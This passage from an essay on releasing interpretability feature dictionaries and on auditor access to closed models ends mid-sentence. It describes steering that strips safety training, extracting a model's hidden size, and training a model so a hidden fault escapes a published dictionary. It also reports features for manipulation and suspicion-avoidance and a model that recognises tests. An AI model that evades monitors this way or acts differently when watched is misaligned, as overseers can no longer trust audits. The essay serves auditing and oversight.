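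Some safety researchers have argued for keeping interpretability methods secret as well as the dictionary files. The argument intensified in 2023 over H3 (short for Hungry Hungry Hippos), a new language model design that drew on interpretability research. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan recalls that safety researchers on Twitter worried about H3 because they saw it as a capability gain that came from interpretability. The case study itself judged that H3 would probably not become the leading design or bring powerful AI much closer, but still concluded from the episode that there was a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research.

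Hobbhahn and Chan were less categorical. They reasoned that people who understand a system better can usually improve it, so safety research may also make models more capable. They knew of very few examples, but they expected tools that were more useful for safety to be more useful for capabilities too. The scarcity of examples might therefore only mean that interpretability was still too weak to help much with either. They recommended first showing work that could greatly improve capabilities to a few trusted people, and publishing the rest widely.

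They also collected a wide range of opinions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a large community whose members shared findings freely with each other but with no one else. A researcher who signed as Lucius thought that real safety would require enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that such understanding could bring massive gains in capability. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis" and thought that research too harmful to publish was usually not worth doing. In the comments, James Payor praised Anthropic's Transformer Circuits papers but expected that publishing them had been harmful. Anthropic later published its main dictionary papers in the same series.

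Another commenter quoted the argument that interpretability is partly tool-building, and that tools get better when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small repairs. This applies directly to dictionaries. If so, keeping a tool secret does more harm than keeping a single brilliant insight secret.

Christopher Potts of Stanford, who defends interpretability research, offers some evidence that supports concerns about release. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he credits long study of attention mechanisms with numerous fundamental improvements to models. Potts adds that much of this study was free-form analysis, unlike the highly structured kind most prominent in interpretability, so it doesn't tell us much about dictionaries.

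This debate gives little support to withholding dictionary files. The participants mostly feared that general insights would help people build better models, whereas a dictionary applies to only one layer of one model. Hobbhahn and Chan guessed that a "sparse coding scheme", such as a sparse autoencoder, would be less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into how language models work. OpenAI and Anthropic published their training methods and kept the files, but anyone who takes the 2023 worry seriously should probably have preferred that they release the files and withhold the methods.

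### Five risks of releasing the files

Publishing a dictionary could do harm in several ways. The table gives the risk that publication adds to what people can already do.

| Risk | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Steering weakens safety training | Small, since fine-tuning already does this | None while outsiders can't edit activations |
| Files disclose the model's size | None, since the size is public | Hidden size; also the layer count if the set covers every layer |
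| Example texts expose private data | Only if the lab attaches private text | Only if the lab attaches private text |
| Rivals learn from the files | Anyone adapting the model can use them in training | Hints about what the model represents, but no working tool |
| People optimise against the tool | Real, for anyone who alters and redistributes the model | Small for outsiders; the developer can do it anyway |

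### Steering against safety training

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and steering can undo some of that training. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering systematically weakened safety training in an audit of six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, made a model give safer answers to prompts designed to get around its safety training by steering it with dictionary features. Morise warns that the technique is dual-use, because someone could reverse a direction that improves safety, and recommends that practical systems keep separate safeguards on their output.

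Morise also examined the ten features with the most influence on the result. Four were obviously connected to dangerous content or to complying and refusing. The other six responded to ordinary phrases used to manage a conversation. If that is typical, a publisher who deletes features with alarming labels, as Goodfire did, will still release many of the features that affect safety.

Steering is a clumsy way to control a model, which limits how far steering can be misused. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes tests of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet at different strengths. The model's general knowledge scores stayed fairly stable under moderate steering but fell sharply beyond that, sometimes until the model was unusable. Steering also had side effects. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature about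 immigration changed it by only 3.9 per cent.

Somebody who only wants a model to stop refusing may not care about side effects like these. Bad behaviour may also be easier to produce by steering than good behaviour. The Qwen team tried to steer models toward better answers to train on but gave up, explaining that "undesirable behaviors are easier to induce than correct ones". They were working on endless repetition, not harmful requests, so this evidence is only suggestive.

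The standard reply is that people with open weights can remove safeguards without a dictionary. Ryzhenkov and Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, made this point in notes explaining Anthropic's dictionary work to policymakers. They concluded that Anthropic's method introduced no new risk of this kind, because fine-tuning (training a model a little further on new examples) already removes safety training efficiently.

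This shows what is already possible, but a dictionary could make it easier. Ryzhenkov and Volkov thought that dictionaries might remove the need for a fine-tuning dataset, and that adapting a model would become more accessible within a year or two.

The evidence that a dictionary makes steering easier is mixed. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which a feature steered Claude successfully, then built directions without the dictionary by comparing activations on one or two examples with and without the concept. These directions worked about as well in two cases and failed in the other five. But people who want to steer a model can usually collect more examples, and Templeton and colleagues thought simpler methods might then do as well or better, as simple baselines later did in AxBench. Releasing a dictionary therefore seems to add little risk for open-weight models.

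Outsiders can't at present use a released dictionary to manipulate a closed model, because ordinary services don't let them change its activations. Thieves who stole the weights could, but they could also fine-tune the model.

### Disclosing the model's size

A model's hidden size is the length of its residual-stream vectors. Each feature direction in a residual-stream dictionary has the same length, so anyone who opens the file can see the model's hidden size. If a release has one dictionary for every layer, they can also count the layers.

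Together these numbers allow a rough estimate of the whole model. For a standard design with $L$ layers and hidden size $d$, a common rule of thumb for the number of parameters is

$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2$$

For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, the rule gives about 7.2 billion parameters, close to the true 8 billion. The rule fails badly for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and a hidden size of 2,048. It gives 2.4 billion parameters, but the model has about 30 billion. This model is a "mixture of experts", in which each layer contains many alternative MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token. A dictionary doesn't reveal how many MLPs each layer has, so a rival would learn much less about the size of a closed model built this way.

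The risk doesn't exist for open-weight models, because their developers publish these numbers. For closed models, some of the numbers may already be known. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked out the hidden sizes of several OpenAI models by querying them through the normal paid service. For two older models, ada and babbage, they extracted the entire final matrix for under $20 and confirmed hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its full matrix would cost under $2,000.

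Carlini and colleagues discuss defences against their attack, so it may not work on current models. The attack targets the model's last step and does not reveal the layer count. A lab that wanted to protect the layer count could reveal only the hidden size by releasing a dictionary for a single layer and describing that layer's position loosely, as Anthropic did with "the middle layer".

### Exposing training text or user conversations

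A dictionary release can expose sensitive text through the examples that publishers attach to show what activates each feature, though the matrices themselves contain no text. If a lab took the examples from its own training data, readers would see parts of a dataset that the lab may consider secret or have no right to republish. If it took them from user conversations, they could contain anything that people type into a chatbot.

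Anthropic avoided this with Claude 3 Sonnet by taking its examples from public datasets. But public text can also contain private details, and some excerpts for a feature about Los Angeles include telephone numbers and an email address.

Labs run inspection tools on real conversations. The May 2026 blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that Anthropic used a newer tool on conversations from users who had opted in to having their data used for training. The tool turns activations into English sentences, so it isn't a feature dictionary, but a lab could collect examples for a dictionary from the same conversations. The post gives an overall rate from this work, which reveals far less than excerpts would.

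This risk is the same for open and closed models, and it is the easiest to avoid. The lab can publish the matrices without examples, or choose the examples from public text and remove personal details. With an open-weight model, outsiders can then find new examples by running their own text through it.

### Helping rivals

*Qwen-Scope* has the best evidence that dictionaries are worth money to a developer, because the Qwen team used features to train better models. One of its targets was unwanted language switching, where a model answering in one language suddenly produces another. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model good answers and doesn't directly discourage the switch. The Qwen team first looked at the feature for Chinese and found that its strength climbed over the few tokens before a switch. They then added a penalty to the usual training loss. In simplified form, it is

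$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} + \lambda \sum_{s} \max\big(0,\; f_s(x) - \alpha_s\big)$$

The sum runs over the features for the unwanted language. $f_s(x)$ is the strength of feature $s$ before the encoder zeroes the small values, $\alpha_s$ is its average for the language of the training text, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies only when one of these features is stronger than its average $\alpha_s$.

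The Qwen team tested the method on five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with Chinese, Russian and Korean as the unwanted languages. In most settings it cut switching into these languages by more than half. In one run of the smallest Qwen model, the share of answers with unwanted Chinese fell from 0.81 to 0.22 per cent, and unwanted Korean disappeared. The gains were smaller on Qwen3-8B, where unwanted Chinese fell from 0.96 to 0.66 per cent. Some scores on other tasks rose and others fell. For Qwen3-8B, a general knowledge score fell by about two points and a coding score rose by more than two.

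These are small percentages to begin with, but a company with millions of users would notice them.

A second project tried to reduce answers that repeat themselves endlessly. Models rarely produce these during reinforcement learning, where they practise on problems and learn from the scores of their answers. So the team used steering to make the model repeat itself, and put one such answer into each group of practice answers. In three models, this reduced repetition much faster and much further than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The team couldn't simply penalise the repetition features, because the same features were active when a user had asked the model to repeat something.

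The team also looked for safety-related features that the existing safety data rarely activated, and wrote new examples to activate them. Training on 4,000 real examples and 4,000 of these new ones gave a safety accuracy of 77.75 per cent, compared with 71.75 per cent for 8,000 real examples and 78.75 per cent for 120,000. A developer could use this method to reach similar accuracy with much less data.

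All this shows that a lab benefits from having a dictionary for its own model, but a rival wouldn't necessarily benefit from seeing it. The penalty above requires $f_s(x)$, which a rival can't compute without the closed model's activations, and a dictionary for Claude won't work on anyone else's model. Rivals can instead copy the method, which the Qwen team published in full. But dictionaries for an open-weight model are directly useful to rivals, because a competitor who builds a product on Qwen can use Qwen's dictionaries to improve that product.

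A closed model's dictionary might contain clues about how the company built the model. A rival could see from the labels which subjects have many fine-grained features, and might guess from this what was in the training data. The Qwen team suggests comparing features before and after later stages of training to see whether those stages leave readable traces. If they do, a rival could learn something about a company's training recipe, but would need activations from both versions of the model as well as the dictionary.

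### Optimising against the inspection tool

Penalising a feature for Chinese during training reduced language switching, but the same method could make a dictionary useless for inspection. If a developer penalised a feature for deception, the model could lower the penalty either by becoming less deceptive or by representing deception in a way that the dictionary doesn't pick up.

The toy dictionary from earlier shows how small a change can stop a feature from firing. With every threshold at 4.5, the activation (3, 4, 0.2) sets off the fourth feature, whose direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), at strength 5. If training moves the activation to (3, 3, 0.2), the strength drops to 4.2 and the feature no longer fires. The other features don't fire either, since their strengths are 3, 3 and 0.2. The auditor therefore sees no active features, yet the model behaves as before if its later layers have learned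 to treat the new activation as they treated the old one. An auditor who receives only a list of active features would miss the change, but could notice something odd by measuring the reconstruction error, which now contains the whole activation.

Nanda raised this worry in the 2023 discussion, writing that using interpretability during training might improve models, or might break the tools and make "the failures more subtle". The Qwen results are mildly reassuring because the team measured success by checking the model's answers for text in the unwanted language, rather than by relying on the features. Deception is harder to detect in a model's answers, so a similar experiment on deception would be much harder to trust.

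Keeping the dictionary private hinders outsiders who want to hide a fault from auditors, but not the developer, who already has the dictionary. If it were published, someone could fine-tune an open-weight model to contain a hidden fault, check that the fault activates no suspicious features, and distribute the altered model. Auditors who relied on the same dictionary would miss the fault. Outsiders can't alter the weights of a closed model. They could try to write prompts that avoid certain features, but they couldn't tell whether they had succeeded without seeing the model's activations.

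The risk that people will train a model to evade a published dictionary is probably the best reason for keeping one secret, and it applies to open-weight models too. But it only justifies holding back some dictionaries. A lab could publish one and keep another, trained separately, to check models that people may have trained to evade the published one. Those checks would still have to include the reconstruction error, since a model altered to evade one dictionary might also evade a similar one.

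### Letting the lab inspect its own model

A lab could answer all of these worries by doing the inspection itself. In 2023, Anthropic hoped that interpretability would one day allow something like a "code review" of its models, to find unsafe parts or give strong guarantees of safety. It now does a version of this. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary, describes how Anthropic inspected Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026. The company trained a sparse autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the layers of a version of the model that had already had some of its later training. Its researchers then looked for features that had a causal effect on the model's behavior and found ones for "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion", among others. Anthropic published the findings in the model card, the document that describes a new model and its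 tests.

Internal teams have advantages over outside auditors. They can train the dictionary on the right version of the model, run any prompt, steer as much as they like, and compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic used the tool that turns activations into English and found signs that Claude was treating the interaction as a test on 26 per cent of the tasks in a coding benchmark, against less than 1 per cent of real conversations. An outside auditor would need access to users' conversations to make that comparison, and many users would reasonably object.

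The main objection to keeping dictionaries inside the lab is that the company would be judging itself. Its researchers choose which prompts to run and which features to follow up, and the company decides what to publish, often when it has a product to launch. Even an honest team with limited time may stop looking once the results seem good enough.

Stephen Casper, who has long criticised interpretability research for its lack of practical use, raised a related doubt in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024). Casper admired the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet but was starting to worry that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* makes a narrower complaint about the English-translation tool, that Anthropic's press release left out three structural problems the company's own paper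 acknowledges. If so, the press release would have given readers too good an impression of the tool.

The labs' best reply is their record of publishing results that don't flatter them. In *Evaluating feature steering*, Anthropic called its findings mixed, reported the side effects in detail and concluded that feature steering may not yet be reliable. Anthropic also argues in *Core Views* that if it could detect bad behaviour inside a model, it could warn others that the model is unsafe. Competitors read this work closely. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda calls Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested "great work" and credits it as an influence.

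This record is a reason to take the published findings seriously. But Nanda could judge only what Anthropic had described, and Google DeepMind can't rerun the experiments on Claude. A reader of a model card also can't tell whether the researchers looked for a feature and didn't find it, or never looked. To find out, someone outside the company would need to be able to run further tests.

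## The case for giving vetted auditors access without publishing

An outside auditor could run further tests on a closed model without having a copy of it. The company would keep the model and the dictionary on its own computers, run the auditor's prompts through both, and send back the results. Researchers call this structured access. It would give auditors the model's activations, or at least the features computed from them, which publishing the dictionary alone would not. The company would avoid most of the risks of release, but auditors would depend on the company for every test.

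### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors with only black-box access can show that a fault exists, by finding an input that triggers it, but can't show that a fault is absent, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. One example in the paper is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who suspects that a model changes its answers when users say they are liberal or conservative can use black-box access only to compare answers to a sample of questions. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics internally, so it is unlikely to tailor its answers to them, even on questions nobody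 has tried.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any process they like on a model indirectly but not copy its parameters. They say this allows every white-box technique they list, including interpretability and fine-tuning. If they are right, keeping the files on the company's servers doesn't limit what an auditor can study. But they are describing an ideal interface, and they concede that building one that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once is still a research problem.

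Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the necessary minimum. They compare it to crash-testing a car; an auditor who also had the weights could inspect every part. A crash test gives direct evidence about the car on sale and exposes few trade secrets. Auditors can also run the same test on models from different companies, and keep using it after a company changes its design. Feature dictionaries are harder to reuse after a design change, because auditors would have to learn a new set of features with every release.

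The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests reveal nothing about what the developers intended and that some audits need more access. They suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, in which the auditor states what the company is presumed to have done, decides how much evidence would overturn that presumption, and requests the access needed to collect that evidence. An auditor would then get activations only when a particular question required them.

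Their weakest claim is that black-box test results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, unlike the answers of human recruiters, who can misreport their preferences when somebody is checking. But a model that recognises a test, as Claude sometimes seems to, might behave differently during it, and an auditor who sees only outputs might never notice.

### Three levels, and a few days to use them

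*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which Casper co-wrote, defines three access levels based on these distinctions and matches each to a standard in the EU's Code of Practice for the most capable models.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What else they get | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning; test versions without safety training | System prompt, list of safeguards, outline of training topics | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
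| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, change how it picks tokens and see the probability of each token | Detailed description of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also read and change activations, and fine-tune towards any goal | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

An auditor would need AL3 access to use a feature dictionary. This is slightly odd, because the paper's more detailed classification counts merely observing activations as grey-box access, yet the list for AL2, the grey-box level, omits activations. A company could reasonably let auditors read features without granting the rest of AL3, since this is much less risky than letting them change the model at will.

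The paper judges that companies can clearly achieve AL2 today. It describes AL3 as experimental and found that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

In practice, evaluators get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The paper suggests that a company could partly make up for a short test by giving deeper access. For example, evaluators who can see the probability of each token need fewer samples to get a reliable result. But the paper notes that evaluators typically need more time to use additional forms of access. A week would not be long to learn a dictionary with a hundred thousand features. Auditors could prepare by practising on a dictionary for an earlier version of the model, if the company trained one.

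### A worked design

In this hypothetical design, a closed model has activations of 2,048 numbers and a dictionary like Qwen's, with 131,072 features, of which 100 are active on each token. The auditor wants to test the model for the political sycophancy in Casper and colleagues' example.

1. The lab computes a hash of the model file and another of the dictionary file, and gives both to the auditor. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.
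2. The auditor writes 200 questions in two versions, one from a user who claims to be liberal and one from a user who claims to be conservative, and sends all 400 prompts.
3. The lab runs the model on each prompt, captures the activation for every token at the dictionary's layer, and passes it through the encoder.
4. For each token, the lab returns the numbers and strengths of the 100 active features and the size of the reconstruction error. For each feature that fired, it also sends the label and some example texts.
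5. The auditor compares the average strength of each feature in the two sets. Features for the words "liberal" and "conservative" will differ most where those words appear, so the auditor looks instead at the last token before the answer, to see whether the model is still carrying the information.
6. The auditor asks the lab to suppress the most suspicious feature and run the prompts again. The lab checks the dose against an agreed limit, returns the new answers and logs the request.

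If the two sets of answers become more alike after step 6, the feature probably helps cause the pandering. The auditor should also ask the lab to suppress a few unrelated features by the same amount, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

With prompts of 50 tokens, the lab would return two million feature strengths in step 4, each with its feature number. Raw activations for the same prompts would be about 41 million numbers.

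Without the error size in step 4, an auditor might mistake an empty list of features for good news, even if the dictionary had missed the whole activation, as in the earlier toy example.

Step 6 needs some limit because steering can weaken safety training. Forbidding steering on certain features would often rule out the ones an auditor most wants to test. The lab would probably do better to allow steering on those features in an isolated copy of the model, limit the steering strength, and keep dangerous outputs on its own servers.

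### What this would leak

In this design, the lab never sends an activation, so the auditor doesn't see the model's hidden size. Working it out from the strengths would be hard. Each strength gives the auditor one equation about the activation, but each token adds 100 equations and 2,048 unknowns, so collecting more tokens never provides enough equations. This is only a counting argument, and a clever attack might exploit regularities in the activations.

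A lab that sent raw activations as well as strengths would give away much more. When feature $i$ fires, its strength is

$$f_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

where $x$ is the activation, $w_i$ is the feature's row of the encoder matrix and $b_i$ is a constant. An auditor who knows $f_i$ and $x$ has only 2,049 unknowns left, and they are the same for every token. After 2,049 sufficiently varied tokens on which the feature fires, the auditor can solve for all of them. Repeating this for other features would recover the encoder for every feature that fires often enough.

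Casper and colleagues warn of a similar problem with sharing a model's weights. They argue that sharing a small subset is unlikely to do harm, but that sharing the products of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct the weights. A rule such as "never share weights" is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. They suggest letting companies object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate the objections.

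The labels and example texts would also reveal something about what the model represents, and a dishonest auditor could use the feature reports to look for prompts that avoid the company's monitors. *Expanding External Access* recommends precautions common in other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, expiring accounts and activity logs. Casper and colleagues add that a lab's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

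### What the auditor still couldn't do

An auditor who receives only features and an error size can't trace causes through attention, train a rival dictionary or find out what the missing part of an activation represents. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in the classifier version of the sycophancy test. If no feature distinguishes liberal users from conservative ones, the information could still be in the part that the dictionary missed, so the auditor would also want to train a probe on the full activations.

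A lab could let auditors train a probe on its model's activations without sending them the activations. Casper and colleagues describe a "flexible query" arrangement, in which auditors write their tests on mock versions of the model and data, then submit the code to run on the real ones. The code could train the probe on the lab's servers and return only its accuracy. Auditors could then do most of what they could do with the weights and dictionary, although someone at the lab would have to check that each piece of code didn't leak confidential information.

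### Confirming that the right model ran

A hash lets the auditor check that a file hasn't changed, but in the design above the auditor must still trust the lab to have run that file. It can help to run the file in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The chip signs a record of the software in the enclave, a process called attestation, and the auditor can check that record against the code and files both sides agreed on.

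Attestation doesn't establish that customers get the same model. To check, the auditor could send some of the prompts to the public service and compare the answers. Small differences are normal, because services often add randomness and their own instructions, but a consistent difference in style or ability would be suspicious. The auditor would have to repeat the comparison after release, since the lab could update the public version at any time. Attestation also doesn't show whether the lab removed features before computing the hash.

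Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the special hardware unnecessary. They let a company prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the model. According to *Expanding External Access*, privacy tools of this kind must first become more efficient on large computations.

### Hosted research services

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US National Science Foundation project, is the best working example of the remote part of this design. It gives researchers and students free remote access to large open-weight models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as one of these models, and few universities could run it themselves.

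Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain how researchers can study a model that runs on a remote server. A researcher writes ordinary code that describes which activations to read or change. The NNsight software records these operations as a graph and sends it to the server, which inserts them into the model's computation. The server returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. In one example, the researcher gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10, and the model inverts the prompt's meaning by completing it with a word like "lie". Researchers can also include other networks in the code, so they could run a feature dictionary on the server and download only the features.

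The service was built to fill a gap in interpretability research. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61 per cent of those published since February 2023 still studied models that scored below 40 per cent on a widely used knowledge test, even though much better open models existed. They suspect this is partly because large models are difficult to run.

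Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *eDIF*, describe a European version with a selection process closer to vetting. They chose 16 of 29 applicants based on expertise, computing needs and whether the experiments would fit the hardware. The chosen researchers came from seven countries and had access from 12 May to 25 June 2025. They could read and change activations in models with up to 70 billion parameters, and some used this to work with sparse autoencoders. In the last week they sent more than 700 requests on a single day, and they rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. Models sometimes froze. Downloading activations was also slow, which is another reason to run the dictionary on the server.

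Both projects show that many outsiders can share one model and run white-box experiments on it remotely. But both host open-weight models, which have no secrets to protect, so they provide no evidence about whether the same software would stop a determined thief from stealing a closed model.

Goodfire's online service for Llama 3.3 70B came closer to the feature reports in the worked design. Any customer could use the dictionary without handling the files, but the company had first deleted some of the features. Since Llama is open-weight, a customer who distrusted the company's choices could have trained another dictionary, an option that an auditor of a closed model would not have.

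### Enclaves and pre-release tests

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the non-profit OpenMined tested a secure enclave with Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024. The test used public stand-ins for the secret material: GPT-2 in place of Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and data. Staff on both sides reviewed and signed the code, and the enclave then ran it and sent the results only to the researcher. The process took 28 minutes. File transfers and computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

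The researcher in this test could still see the model's architecture, which a company would want to hide. Trask and colleagues suggest using NNsight to fix this. If that works, an auditor could run a feature dictionary inside an enclave without learning the model's design.

Google DeepMind went further in August 2026 by using a real closed model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, an auditing organisation, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. They did this without seeing the weights or showing Google the prompts or answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present this mainly as a way to stop test questions from leaking into training. The evaluators had black-box access, meaning they sent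 prompts and got responses. A feature dictionary would have been a second confidential file to load into the enclave, which could presumably have returned features along with the answers.

Government institutes have had deeper access to companies' safeguards than to their models' activations. According to *Expanding External Access*, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of the filters that screen prompts and answers, along with details of their design and known weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* mentions daily contact and frequent technical discussions during critical phases. A leak of the filters and their details would directly help people misuse the models. If a company can trust government testers with that material, the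 need for secrecy alone is a poor reason to refuse them a list of features.

| Arrangement | Who got in | How deep | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | Researchers and students | Read and change activations of open models | Continuing service |
| European pilot | 16 selected researchers | Same, up to 70 billion parameters | About six weeks |
| Goodfire's service | Customers | Filtered features of an open Llama model | While the company offered it |
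| Enclave test, 2024 | A researcher, with staff of Anthropic and the UK institute | Approved code on GPT-2 | 28 minutes |
| Enclave pilot, 2026 | AVERI and Singapore's institute | Prompts and answers from a closed Gemini model | Not announced |
| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and the UK institute | No white-box access | Less than a week |

A company could also invite auditors to its offices and let them work on its machines. Casper and colleagues point to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site auditors could use the same tools as the company's researchers, so nobody would need to build a special interface. They could also ask those researchers which features turned out to be misleading. But travel and supervision are expensive, and no AI company is known to have let outside auditors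 inspect a closed model's activations this way.

### What auditors can demand in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice offers them one way to comply. Its drafters assumed that the relevant part, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

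Companies that sign the Code agree to give evaluation teams adequate access to a model, including "as appropriate" its activations, gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output) and raw output scores. They also agree to provide enough computing and enough time, for which the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example. They must normally use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, and give both the same resources. The clause does not mention feature dictionaries or other interpretability tools, so an outside team could argue for access to activations but would have a weaker claim to a dictionary that the company had trained for itself.

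Much depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which the glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers of such models accept as best. So long as no provider gives outsiders activations, a company can argue that best practice doesn't include sharing them. An auditor could reply that assessing or reducing the risk comes first, and that some faults are very hard to find without looking inside the model.

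A company can also skip outside testing if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. After release, signatories must give free access to enough independent evaluators, whom they choose by published criteria. That access covers the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning, but activations are not listed.

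Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies with the EU AI Act in another way. The Act gives individual auditors no right of access to models, but Article 92 lets the European Commission appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't list activations, but "other technical means" seems broad enough to cover them. Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the rules, including by requesting access to models, on 2 August 2026.

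### Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute works by agreement, and its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has no regulatory power and that companies don't tell its researchers how they train their top models. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, has similar agreements with US companies. NIST is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's data. That project will inform voluntary standards, so it may make access easier to grant without making it compulsory.

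US state laws mostly require companies to publish information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, from 2025, makes large developers publish a safety framework and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing new models. A company that involved none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, also from 2025, focuses on safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Neither law gives auditors a right to access activations or interpretability tools.

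A draft bill from members of Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators could then use files that must not leave the building, but they would still need the authority to choose a prompt and see which features fire.

### When the lab controls the access

One objection to structured access is that a lab could watch auditors' queries to learn what they suspect, then fix only the answers they tested and leave the underlying fault alone. Under the Code, companies promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluations without the evaluators' permission. Isaac and colleagues write that contracts and no-logging rules already kept evaluators' prompts confidential before their pilot. With an enclave, auditors no longer have to rely on a lab's promise to keep their queries private.

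An enclave that hides the prompts would also stop the lab from reading a log of what the auditor steered. The lab would so have to write its limits, such as a maximum steering strength, into the code that both sides approve. It would learn the auditor's general method from that code, but not the prompts or features the auditor chose.

Another objection is that the lab decides which layers have a dictionary, how long the test lasts and often who qualifies as an auditor. In the European pilot, 13 of the 29 applicants didn't get in, even though they were only asking to use open models. Anybody can inspect a published dictionary, including people no selection committee would have picked. The Code's standards for time and resources would help, and so would its definition of an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the company, but neither would bring in the large and varied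 group of searchers that publication allows.

The results may not reach the public either. The Star reports that the UK institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. When evaluators test a model after release, the Code lets the company delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, apart from exceptional cases. It also bars legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who follow its rules. These protections matter as much as the technical design, because outsiders gain little from an auditor who can see every feature but can't report what it does.

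The hardest objection to answer is that a company can withdraw voluntary access. In September 2026, Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. The institute had no power to require access, and the decision reportedly caused concern within the British government.

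Publishing the dictionary would not have helped the institute, which would still have had no activations from the new model. The remedy for a closed model is a legal duty to keep access open, with a regulator who can settle disputes. Publication works better for an open-weight model, since nobody can take the files back.

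## The case for asking for something other than dictionaries

An auditor who gets access to a closed model, whether by law or by invitation, still has to decide what to ask for. Some of the teams that built the best-known feature dictionaries have since put more effort into other tools, and their reasons suggest that auditors should too. Simple classifiers are better than dictionaries at detecting a problem the auditor can already name. A model's neurons may turn out to be readable without a dictionary. And newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences.

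These teams were mostly deciding what to research, not what auditors should demand. But all of their alternatives need the model's weights or activations.

### Probes for known problems

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model registers that a user means harm. The auditor collects prompts with and without harmful intent, runs the model on them, and fits a linear probe to the activations:

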